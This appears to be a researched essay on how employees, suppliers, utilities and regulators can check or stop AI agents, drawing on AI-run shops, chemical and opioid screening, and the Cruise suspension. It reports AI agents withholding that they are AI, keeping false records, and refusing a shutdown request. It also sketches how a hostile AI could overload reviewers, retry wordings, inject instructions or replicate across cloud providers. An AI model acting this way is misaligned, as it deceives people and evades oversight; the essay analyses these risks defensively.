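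The café opened in Stockholm on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Its manager is an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona does almost everything else.

Neither business can do much without people. An agent with a corporate card and cameras can't unlock a door, and RetailWire reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for the shop's opening day.

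### What applicants knew

Job applicants were the first people who could have turned Luna down. Luna advertised on Indeed and other job sites and invited 20 candidates to interview. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Good Morning America that it sometimes offered a job after about three minutes. Luna rejected computer science students for their lack of retail experience, although the founders thought them promising.

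Luna did not volunteer to job candidates that it was an AI, as Andon Labs disclosed in its launch post. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of that post, Luna withheld this when it judged that telling candidates would hurt its chances of hiring them. dev.ua and RetailWire both report that Luna told candidates it was an AI if they asked. Luna said it left this out of the job advertisement because mentioning it would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants".

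This is milder than inventing a vision impairment, because Luna left something out and, as far as the reports show, did not lie when asked. But the effect on applicants is similar, because people who object to working for an AI can refuse only if they know they would be working for one. Luna withheld this because some people would have refused. Applicants who have never heard of AI managers also have no reason to ask. It is less clear whether Mona told the café's applicants. Farrant's *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* describes Mona's phone interviews but not what Mona said about itself.

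### Baristas who corrected the orders

Mona's staff have had a lot to correct. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, according to a company post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept going off, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually used a shelf to show customers its purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk.

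They caught these mistakes easily because they could see the evidence and knew their kitchen. They also seem to have found it easy to object. Kajetan Grzelczak, the barista who made the shelf, told Farrant that Mona was a good boss who gave him a lot of freedom to voice his opinions, and that the café was nicer than others he had worked in.

But the goods on the shelf had already arrived. The baristas stopped Mona from cooking eggs in the wrong oven, but not from buying the eggs. This hardly matters with napkins, but at the paint-ingredient plant it would mean finding the solvent already in the tank, when it is too late to cancel the order.

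An employee in San Francisco ignored Luna for less admirable reasons. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card, and Luna agreed but then withdrew permission. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee planned to leave the shop unattended, and Luna's reply included the word "STOP". A manager who isn't in the room is fairly easy to disobey, like Milgram's experimenter when he was absent. This can help when the manager is wrong, but it also let this employee disobey reasonable instructions.

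### Suppliers, police and inspectors

When Mona detects a mistake in an order, it often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it, and the suppliers have to sort it out. Some suppliers had evidently filled the strange orders, since thousands of gloves reached a small café. They may have seen no reason to question them, because a wholesaler doesn't know how many gloves a café already has and profits when a customer buys too many.

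Mona applied through the police's online service for a permit to put seats outside, and enclosed a sketch it had drawn of the street, which it had never seen. The police returned the application for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. The service did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use online. If it had, a person would have had to put their name to the application before it was submitted.

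This worked as it should for an honest mistake, because the police found the fault and the applicant fixed it. But an applicant with something to hide could also learn from each rejection what to change, and an AI can resubmit with almost no effort. A better drawing gives the police no new information about who wants the permit or why.

Swedish labour inspectors also looked at the café, and Petersson said at a conference in June that it had passed. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his statement but gives no details of what the inspectors examined. Petersson founded the business, so his account deserves some caution. Even if it is accurate, a workplace inspection would mostly establish that the baristas' conditions were acceptable on the day. Inspectors don't normally have to ask whether a manager has hidden goals. A small café also may not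 have a safety representative who can stop a task on everyone's behalf.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, which to the company's knowledge was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But Luna had lost track of the handbook. For months it had given informal warnings and arranged extra training, but had taken no contractual action.

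People then guided the decision at nearly every stage. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first proposed a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Company staff checked the legal and ethical implications. A human delivered the news because Luna thought it should come in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

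As the legal employer, Andon Labs had the formal authority to reject the AI's recommendation. But the people who reviewed the recommendation worked for the company that had prompted it, so their review was hardly independent. The case is reasonable evidence that an AI's decision to dismiss someone needs people to take effect, at least under this arrangement, but it is almost no evidence that those people would have blocked a bad dismissal.

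The arrangement also protects staff who might want to refuse an order. Andon Labs guarantees the employees' pay and says that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, though its launch post added "For now." One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he'd ever had and his boss was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal didn't unsettle him, and he thought his former colleague had been unreliable.

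A company less interested in AI safety might not build in those protections, and newer agents may need less encouragement. Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same conclusion, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Petersson says a human manager would have acted much sooner. He also worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live with the result if such models can fire them.

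According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the company steps in only when the agent's decision is illegal or unethical. Dismissing someone who is late three days out of four is neither. But an AI could try to get rid of a worker who had refused a harmful order by searching her record for lateness and recommending dismissal on that ground. A reviewer who checked only whether she had been late would approve. To catch this, the reviewer would have to ask why the AI had raised the matter that week, and whether punctual colleagues who refused orders had also lost their jobs.

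After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified. If it had been trying to replace a worker who refused orders, it would probably have found a replacement soon.

### Mistakes that nobody can see on a shelf

Some of the agents' failures were much harder to spot than the 3,000 gloves. Success mentions a pay gap that Luna set, and according to an SFist headline in April, Luna paid female employees less. This is a problem even if Luna meant no harm. Workers know their own wages but not necessarily their colleagues', so somebody has to compare them to find the gap.

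Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, kept false records. Before the conference in June, about 25 journalists at Fortune asked it to buy supplies for the event and tried hard to make it fail. It received so many requests that it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then bought everything the night before the conference. Until then, a person could have discovered that items were missing by checking the storeroom, but not by reading Vendo's notes.

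Vendo did better against deception. It turned down a request for firearms and rejected a letter naming senior colleagues, which an editor had forged on hotel notepaper with Claude's help. The two vendors of radioactive material in GAO's test had accepted a forged licence. Vendo also refused when one of the journalists asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. An agent that refused its own operator would be dangerous, but the journalist was closer to a customer, and an agent that stopped for any customer would be easy to sabotage.

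All the mistakes that the baristas and the police caught were obvious to anyone who knew the kitchen or the street, and neither Mona nor anyone else was trying to hide them. This is decent evidence that people will correct an AI's blunders during their normal work, without special training or suspicion. A competent harmful plan would not contain such obvious mistakes. If Mona had ordered sensible quantities of ordinary supplies for a harmful purpose, the baristas would have stocked them as usual.

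No one can calculate from these stories how many mistakes people catch, because an error that everybody missed would not appear in them. Andon Labs also chose which stories to publish, and an incident like the exploding eggs is more entertaining than an unchecked invoice. Barmann calls the shop a stunt that mainly promotes the company, although he also thinks it may be an early sign of what ordinary businesses will do.

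A proper test would resemble the trial in which researchers planted errors in nurses' simulated doses. Andon Labs could have its agent place harmless orders that made no sense for a café but came with good explanations, and count how many the staff questioned. The count would be better than no figure, but it would probably overstate how often staff normally question orders, because the baristas would have to agree to the tests beforehand and would then be more alert than usual.

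### People who never agreed to take part

The baristas know that they work in an experiment, but the suppliers who receive the "EMERGENCY" emails and the police who read the application did not agree to take part. Willison, a software developer, thinks experiments that "steal time from people" are unethical. He compares the café to an earlier project whose agents sent the programmer Rob Pike unsolicited emails of gratitude, which infuriated Pike, and he considers the café's behaviour much worse. He wants the human operators to approve anything an agent does that affects outsiders.

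Andon Labs responds that AI employers are coming anyway. Hanna Petersson told Farrant that the company wants to find out what ethical questions AI employers raise before they become a normal part of the job market. That is a fair reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't justify burdening other people with it. The café is also not covering its costs. By early May it had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

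Experiments that make demands on other people can also reduce safety by using up some of the attention that human checks need. A supplier who has dealt with five false emergencies may not read the sixth email carefully, and a police office that receives many machine-drawn sketches has less time for each.

Willison's remedy would spare outsiders most of this, but it would also change what the experiment measures. If somebody at Andon Labs had checked the sketch first, the police would not have seen it, and nobody would have learned whether they would send it back. The company could instead tell suppliers and officials in advance that they are dealing with an AI and let them decline. Some might decline even without being told. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's first two weeks, Luna lists "vendors who ghost me" among the difficulties of the job, though those vendors may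 just have been busy.

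## Suppliers who question or withhold orders

The wholesalers who sent a small café thousands of gloves had no duty to ask what the gloves were for. Sellers of more dangerous goods often have that duty, so they screen their customers. At the company that sells solvent to the paint-ingredient plant, screening would take four steps.

The distributor first checks that the buyer's company exists, that the delivery address belongs to it and that the person placing the order works there. She then compares the order with the stated use, since a plant with one reactor has little reason to buy enough solvent for six. If something doesn't fit, she asks about it, for example which process needs the solvent and which engineer approved the change. Finally she ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. She may need to both refuse and report it, because a buyer she only refuses can go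 to a competitor.

The comparison is good at catching an AI's errors, such as a misplaced decimal point. The identity check catches outsiders who use the company's name, but not an AI that the company itself put in charge of purchasing or the owner of a genuine business who means harm. In those cases the distributor has to rely on the comparison and the questions.

The law requires some form of screening in three trades whose goods can kill many people:

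| Trade | What raises suspicion | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA, sold to federally funded US researchers | A potentially dangerous sequence, or a customer whose identity doesn't check out | Screen both the order and the customer, under a policy that takes effect in stages until late 2027 |
| Explosives precursors in the EU | An implausible use, an unusual quantity or payment method, or reluctance to show identification | Report within 24 hours; refusing is optional |
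| Opioids in the US | An order of unusual size, pattern or frequency | Report the order, and don't ship it unless an investigation clears it |

### Synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order, and researchers assemble it into genes or even the whole genomes of bacteria and viruses. Few other suppliers are as well placed to stop someone from making a biological weapon, but for years US companies screened orders voluntarily.

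*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the US rules on screening nucleic acid orders back to voluntary government guidance in 2010. A later version became a condition of federal research funding. According to the summary *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers had to screen customers and sequences, keep records and report suspicious orders to the FBI. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement took a year and a half.

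A US policy introduced on 5 November 2026 will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Those suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so some of it may not apply until October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has to enforce it without a matching budget.

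The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap, and GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June open letter from scientists and former officials who want mandatory screening. Suppliers might also find it simpler to screen everybody than to run two procedures. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies could adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

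The evidence that DNA screening works is thin. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits. But ARI campaigns for mandatory screening, and any such estimate depends on guesses about how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent it. The evidence that suppliers fall short is a little clearer. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that by 2030 their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets suggest that suppliers do not yet reach those levels.

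Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through. This is a sensible way to make it harder for informed buyers to go straight to the most careless distributor. The drawback is that honest customers and legislators can't tell which suppliers are careless either.

### Explosives precursors

Some ordinary products, including certain cleaning and gardening chemicals, can be used to make bombs at home. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* restricts the general public's access to the more dangerous ones. Businesses can still buy them, so sellers must check that a customer who claims to be a business is one. They must ask for proof of identity of the person entitled to represent the customer, details of the business and the intended use, and then judge whether that use fits the customer's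 business. Sellers can skip these questions if they asked them within the past year and the new order isn't very different.

A seller must also watch for suspicious transactions in these chemicals and a longer list of others. The warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain the use, wants an unusual quantity or combination, won't show identification or insists on an odd way of paying. The seller may refuse such a sale but must report it within 24 hours either way, according to the European Parliament. Online marketplaces have the same duty. It also covers attempted purchases, so a buyer who gives up when questioned can still end up in police records. Each country must keep a contact point open around the clock. HCPN's *Precursors to explosives*, from the Luxembourg government, adds that sellers must train their staff to spot suspicious transactions.

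This kind of reporting has sometimes worked. In 2015, under an earlier version of the rules, staff at a German garden centre told the police about a couple who had bought a listed chemical under a false name. Police found a pipe bomb at the couple's home. A court convicted the man of weapons offences but did not find it proven that he had planned an attack.

Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, avoided his suppliers' suspicion by setting up a farm business, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser. Norwegian customs passed his name to the security service after he made a small purchase from a Polish online shop, but the service did not follow it up before the attack. Closer checks on business customers address the suppliers' failure to detect him. The current regulation would not have prevented the security service's failure, because reporting a purchase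 only helps if someone acts on the report.

Before the current regulation took effect in 2021, criminals reportedly tried to buy precursors online or in member states with looser rules. For that reason, the regulation made the restrictions more uniform.

### The order that led to Khalid Aldawsari

The best-known success of this kind began in late January 2011, when Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old student in Texas, ordered ten bottles of phenol from Carolina Biological Supply for $434.57. Phenol is a routine chemical in college laboratories but can also be used to make an explosive. The company's president told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot*, 2011) that staff realised the order was suspicious one day after shipping it. They recalled it and called the FBI.

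Aldawsari had asked for delivery to a freight company that would hold the package for him. The freight company sent it back and called the police, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012). At the FBI's request, an employee of the supplier then phoned Aldawsari to ask what the phenol was for. He falsely said he was associated with a university and wanted it for "off-campus, personal research". An FBI agent posing as another employee asked again. Aldawsari complained about the questions, cancelled the order and placed one with another company. The FBI arrested him about three weeks after the supplier's report, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison.

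Two businesses independently noticed the same odd order, which made it more likely that somebody would act. But the supplier became suspicious only after it had shipped the package, and Aldawsari had already bought two other ingredients the previous December. He responded to the refusal by going straight to a competitor, and it was the report that stopped him, because it gave investigators time to search his flat and read his journal before he could finish.

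He was also fairly easy to catch. CBS News' *Texas bomb plot* reports that he had used his real name and contact numbers, so the FBI knew at once where to look. His story was weak and he lost patience. A hostile AI buying on behalf of a real company would have a commercial address, a plausible use for the product and no reason to get annoyed. The case is good evidence that suppliers can stop an amateur, but much weaker evidence that they can stop a buyer who has prepared.

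### Opioids

Opioid distributors show what can happen when suspicious orders are profitable and common. In the United States, manufacturers sell these painkillers to distributors, who sell them to pharmacies, and all of them must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The U.S. Code's *Suspicious orders* requires each company to run a system for identifying suspicious orders and to notify the DEA when it finds one.

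The Fourth Circuit's *Cabell County Commission v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025) explains the rest of the duty. Orders are suspicious if they are unusually large, unusually frequent or very different from the normal pattern. A distributor may not ship a suspicious order until it has investigated and resolved the suspicion. The appeals court dates this clarification to 2007, while a panel of West Virginia courts (2023) held that the duty not to ship had existed all along. DEA's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020) proposed more detailed rules. The agency's list of its notices from June to early December 2026 (DEA, 2026) includes a July notice on the subject but no final rule.

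The three largest distributors, which together have about 90 per cent of the market, all had systems that looked reasonable. Each set a monthly limit for every pharmacy and held any order that went over it. AmerisourceBergen set the limit at three times a pharmacy's average monthly purchases over the previous four months. Cardinal set it at four times the average for pharmacies of similar size. The companies presented the systems to the DEA, which did not object.

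But a limit based on a pharmacy's own past orders rises if the pharmacy buys a little more every month. The distributors also raised limits by hand, often when pharmacies were close to exceeding them. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned some pharmacies that they were near their limits and let them ask for an increase, so that the company wouldn't have to report many orders. Some employees of McKesson, the third distributor, described its increases as "almost automatic". Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders from one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, as over the limit and reported 16 of them.

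Cabell County and the city of Huntington are suing the three companies for $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025). The county and city say that 127 million painkillers went to pharmacies in the county between 2006 and 2014. The distributors won at trial in 2022, when the judge found that they had blocked every order their systems identified as suspicious. The appeals court threw out that judgment in October 2025 and sent the case back to the trial court, so no court has yet held the distributors liable in this case.

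The trial judge's finding could be true and still not be very reassuring. A company that defines "suspicious" for itself can block every order it labels that way and still ship most of the bad ones. The distributor risked losing a customer by questioning it, while the harm fell on people who were not part of the sale. The solvent distributor at the plant has a milder version of the same conflict of interest.

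### One true alarm in 1,100

Even a seller with no conflict of interest can find that nearly all flagged orders are harmless when harmful orders are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 order in 100,000 is harmful, and that screening flags 90 per cent of harmful orders and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million orders, 100 would be harmful, and screening would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless orders. Of the 100,089 flagged orders, only about 1 in 1,100 would be harmful.

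Harmless orders are so much more common than harmful ones that most flagged orders are harmless, even though the screening flags 90 per cent of harmful orders and only 1 per cent of harmless ones.

A firm that handles 100,000 orders a year would have about 1,000 flags to review. At half an hour each, that takes 500 hours, or roughly a quarter of one employee's year. Only about one flag every thirteen months would be a harmful order, and the reviewer wouldn't know in advance which one. At $40 an hour, the firm would spend about $22,000 for each harmful order it flagged. That is cheap if the order would have killed somebody. But the firm pays all of it and also loses customers who dislike being questioned, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers.

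Catching more harmful orders barely changes the share of flags that are correct. If screening flagged every harmful order, 1 flag in 1,001 would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would raise the share to about 1 in 112.

A second check that uses different evidence helps even more. Suppose someone phones each flagged customer at a number from the company register, and this clears 99 per cent of the harmless orders while still catching 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Of the 100,089 flags, about 1,081 remain, and 81 of them are true, or 1 in 13, which is enough for an investigator to take seriously. However, the second check lets through nine harmful orders that the first had caught.

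Firms under pressure have easier options. They can tell reviewers to spend two minutes on each flag, or raise the limits so that fewer orders trigger one, as the opioid distributors did. They can let software clear the flags, or sell only to established customers and stop asking them questions. Each option leaves fewer flags to review, and most of the flags removed are false alarms, so a manager looking at last year's results will see no harm in any of them.

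This arithmetic doesn't excuse the opioid distributors, because diverted painkillers were far more common than 1 order in 100,000. If even a tenth of the 775 over-limit orders were bad, there were about 78 bad orders, and 16 reports could not have covered them. A seller therefore needs some idea of how common harmful orders are before she decides that most of her alarms are false.

Punishing missed orders more heavily could also lead distributors to report too much. In February 2026 the DEA immediately suspended a Kentucky distributor, Richie Pharmacal, and DEA (2026) mentioned suspicious customer orders among the duties such companies have to meet. The company is contesting the suspension, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Richie Enterprises LLC v. Bondi* (2026). A distributor that fears losing its business may report everything, leaving the government to review the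 1,100 flags. Reporting a name to the government doesn't ensure that it acts in time, since the Norwegian security service already had Breivik's name on a list before his attacks.

### When software buys from software

Several of the signs that sellers look for are less reliable when the buyer is an AI purchasing agent. Most of the warning signs in the EU regulation describe awkward human behaviour, such as being vague about the use, being reluctant to show identification or offering a lot of cash. An AI with harmful aims would avoid all of them, while a harmless agent might seem vague because it may have been told how much solvent to buy but not why. Treating every agent that can't explain its order as suspicious would multiply false alarms, but if sellers get used to such agents, asking what an order is for, one of their better questions, will stop being a useful check.

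An AI can also overload the people who review flags. Suppose a hostile AI sends the firm 10,000 odd but harmless enquiries, and half of them trigger a flag. When the AI then places the order it needs, the reviewer has 6,000 flags to check instead of 1,000, and five minutes for each instead of thirty.

Many sellers will respond by automating their order desks, which has advantages. Software keeps checking orders the same way after a thousand false alarms. It can compare every order with a company register and the customer's past purchases, and it can warn other sellers within seconds. Carolina Biological Supply became suspicious a day after shipping a package that a program might have held.

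But an automated desk will also keep answering the same buyer without flagging the repetition, whereas a salesperson who hears a fifth version of a story from the same company remembers the first four. Suppose the desk would wrongly accept 2 per cent of the possible wordings of a harmful order. An AI that tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 2 per cent chance, has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, of getting at least one accepted. The seller can fix much of this by counting refused attempts against the customer, whatever the wording, and sending the account to a person after the second or third.

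If the desk runs on a language model, a buyer can hide instructions to the model in their messages. The seller should therefore make the final decision on dangerous goods outside the conversation. For example, a separate program could release the solvent only if the licence number is verified and the order is within the quantity limit, however persuasive the buyer was.

When software handles orders at both companies, an AI's order can get as far as a loaded tanker without anyone at either company reading it. The salesperson's oversight is then only nominal, and the first person who could refuse the order is the driver or the worker at the loading bay.

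### Proving who authorised the purchase

The controlled-drug trade already ties each order to a person. A registered company can sign a power of attorney allowing an individual to order the most tightly controlled drugs on its behalf, as FDA Law Blog's *DEA Fine Tunes Power of Attorney and DEA-222 Requirements* (2026) explains. Purchasers sign electronic orders with a digital certificate that nobody else may use. Since November 2025, a DEA rule (2025) has required buyers to apply for these certificates through a secure online portal. The rule also covers changing and revoking them.

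An AI agent has no obvious way to qualify as such a purchaser. It could still use an employee's certificate if he let it, and the order would look valid to the supplier. Something similar happened between two human companies. Allied Medical Products, a Californian distributor, gave its account name and password to staff at one of its customers, Salus Medical, who used them from at least June 2021 to October 2022 to buy controlled drugs directly. The suppliers, who thought they were selling to Allied, shipped about 3,200 bottles of codeine cough medicine this way, according to the Federal Register (2026). When the DEA asked for Allied's checks on Salus, the company produced paperwork dated a month after the request. Allied never answered the charges, so the DEA treated them as admitted and revoked its registration.

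Payment companies have started to build something similar for AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records a person's consent in digitally signed "mandates". The person signs the exact basket and price if present. Otherwise, the person signs limits in advance, and the agent may buy anything within them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, lets a shop's website check a signature that distinguishes approved agents from unknown bots. In February 2026 NIST asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents.

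These systems should help with an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the seller can see that the owner approved 3,000 pounds of solvent and the agent is ordering 30,000. They also leave a record of who is responsible. How much they restrain an AI depends on how specific the limits are. "Raw materials up to $200,000 a month" would allow nearly every order the AI at the plant might try to place. A mandate for dangerous goods would have to name the substance, the quantity, the delivery address and an expiry date, and a busy manager may not want to sign a new one every week.

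A signature also doesn't prove what the solvent is for. An owner who supplies a drug laboratory will sign, and so will a manager whom the AI has deceived. So the seller still needs to compare the order with the stated use. The EU rule requiring her to identify a human representative helps mainly by giving her somebody to phone. The one-year exemption weakens this safeguard, because an AI that takes over a company's purchasing in March could rely on the identity check that a human colleague passed in January, as long as its orders look much like his.

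### Cutting off electricity, computing and payments

Suppliers can also withhold what the AI itself runs on. This is attractive because it could stop all the AI's plans at once, including those nobody has discovered. The electricity company, the cloud provider and the bank can each cut off service, but they are allowed to do so for different reasons.

A utility generally has to serve anyone who pays. It can disconnect a customer for not paying or for creating a danger, such as faulty wiring, but normally not over a suspicion about what the customer's computers are doing. Texas came closest to requiring an off switch for data centres. Its Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment or procedures that let the utility cut their supply when the grid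 operator orders blackouts. Before ordering blackouts, the operator can tell large users with their own backup generators to run them or reduce demand.

The law is meant to protect the electricity supply of other customers. It applies only during a shortage, so it gives nobody the power to disconnect a data centre because an AI there is misbehaving. A new law could add that power, and the equipment for disconnecting data centres would already be in place. But a data centre can meet the grid's needs by switching to its own diesel generators, which keep its computers running without interruption. To shut down an AI, somebody would also have to stop the generators or their fuel deliveries. Some new data centres have their own gas turbines and depend very little on the grid.

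A utility also can't disconnect a hostile AI without disconnecting everything else in the same building, which may include the systems that handle a hospital's records and a city's payroll. If a utility manager did this because of a false alarm, patients could die.

A cloud provider can be more precise, because it can close one account and leave the others running. Its contracts usually let it suspend a customer who breaks its terms or threatens its security, without going to court. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored its services within days. That September Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. By then the unit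 had reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

In the first case a genuine customer got its service back quickly, but restoring service that quickly would be harmful if the customer were dangerous. In the second, publicity came weeks before the cut-off and gave the customer time to leave. An AI that can copy itself to another provider needs much less time to move than an army does. If copies run at three providers, and each provider independently has an 80 per cent chance of finding and closing the AI's account in time, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. One surviving copy may be enough to restart the others. The providers would do better to agree on a time and close the accounts together, before any of them tells the customer.

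Banks already have a rule of that kind. In the United States a bank has to report many suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, usually within 30 days, and may not tell the customer, so the buyer doesn't learn which payment raised suspicion. A bank also sees a customer's payments to many sellers, so it may notice when a buyer has split an order among ten distributors. But it usually sees only the names and amounts, so it can't tell from a $3,000 payment to a chemical company which chemicals were bought.

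Payment companies can also refuse to deal with a customer. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it lost 95 per cent of its revenue, but it survived, partly by accepting bitcoin. Years of sympathy action by other unions and suppliers did not close Tesla's Swedish business either. Both organisations had people willing to help them get around the refusals. An AI whose owner supports it would have such people too, but an AI acting alone would have to find them, and would find it harder to pay them if its card had been cut off.

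## Regulators who suspend or revoke permits

When an agency suspends a company's permit, the activity becomes unlawful no matter who supplies the company or does the work. A company that loses a supplier can often find another, but it would have to move elsewhere to get a different regulator. Driverless taxis offer the best recent evidence of how this works, because they are AI systems that act in the physical world under permits, and regulators have repeatedly restricted those permits.

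In California the main regulator is the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A company must first test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for a deployment permit to serve the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The deployment permit covers particular areas, types of road, speeds and hours. Under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, a company needs approval before it adds a new type of road or raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

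### How California stops a fleet

Most of what the department knows about a fleet comes from the company that runs it. Companies must report crashes, and every three months they report system failures and cars that got stuck. A police officer who pulls over a driverless car for breaking a traffic law leaves a notice inside it. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the department, or 24 if the officer marked it as urgent. The department can also act on a credible report from the public and demand video, locations and software versions.

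Once the department has found a problem, it can take a slow route or a fast one. The slow route starts with 30 days' written notice. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and if the department hasn't decided by the end of the notice period, the order doesn't take effect until it does. The fast route takes effect at once. The department can use it if, for example, the company misrepresented safety information, used functions it had not disclosed, or poses an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, and the cars stay off the road in the meantime.

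Many agencies suspend a permit at once and revoke it only after a hearing. California's DMV can suspend or revoke a permit either immediately or after a hearing, and it must lift the suspension or revocation once the company has fixed the problem.

How much the department has to prove is less clear. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", one of the main grounds for the slow route. California law would probably require the department to show at a hearing that its case is more likely true than not, the usual standard for an ordinary business licence.

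A regulator can justify an immediate, temporary stop with much weaker evidence than a permanent ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a safe company for three weeks costs $10 million, while leaving a dangerous one running for that time does $190 million of harm. If *p* is the chance that the company is dangerous, stopping it is the better choice when 190*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 5 per cent. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A permanent ban costs a safe company far more than a three-week stop, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence for it.

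The department's director, or an employee whom the director appoints, runs the hearing, so the agency reviews its own order. A company that loses can challenge the decision in state court. The court may put the order on hold while it considers the case, unless it finds that this would be against the public interest.

### What Cruise showed the regulator

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) reports that the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour, before it stopped for good.

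Cruise staff met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the following day and showed them video from the car's cameras. According to the DMV, the footage ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect.

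Cruise maintained that it had shared the video promptly. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing all of it. The firm also found that the employees knew about the dragging but never mentioned it.

So Cruise's driverless cars could keep operating for 22 days after the collision, including 11 days after the department had the full video. The omission accounts for much of the delay. The department also made it a separate ground for the suspension because it hindered a timely evaluation of the cars' safety.

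Questions from more than one agency exposed the omission. A company that leaves something out has to leave it out everywhere, which is hard when several employees are talking to several agencies. An AI that drafted every report and briefing could easily keep the story consistent.

Cruise obeyed the order. It learned of the suspension at 10:30 that morning, KQED reported, and said it would stop driverless operations in San Francisco. Two days later it stopped them in the rest of the country, although the order covered only California. In November it recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. A year after the suspension, it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service in California.

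The order also included a reminder to Cruise that police may impound any vehicle operating under a suspended permit. Cruise complied, so the case provides little evidence of how well that power works.

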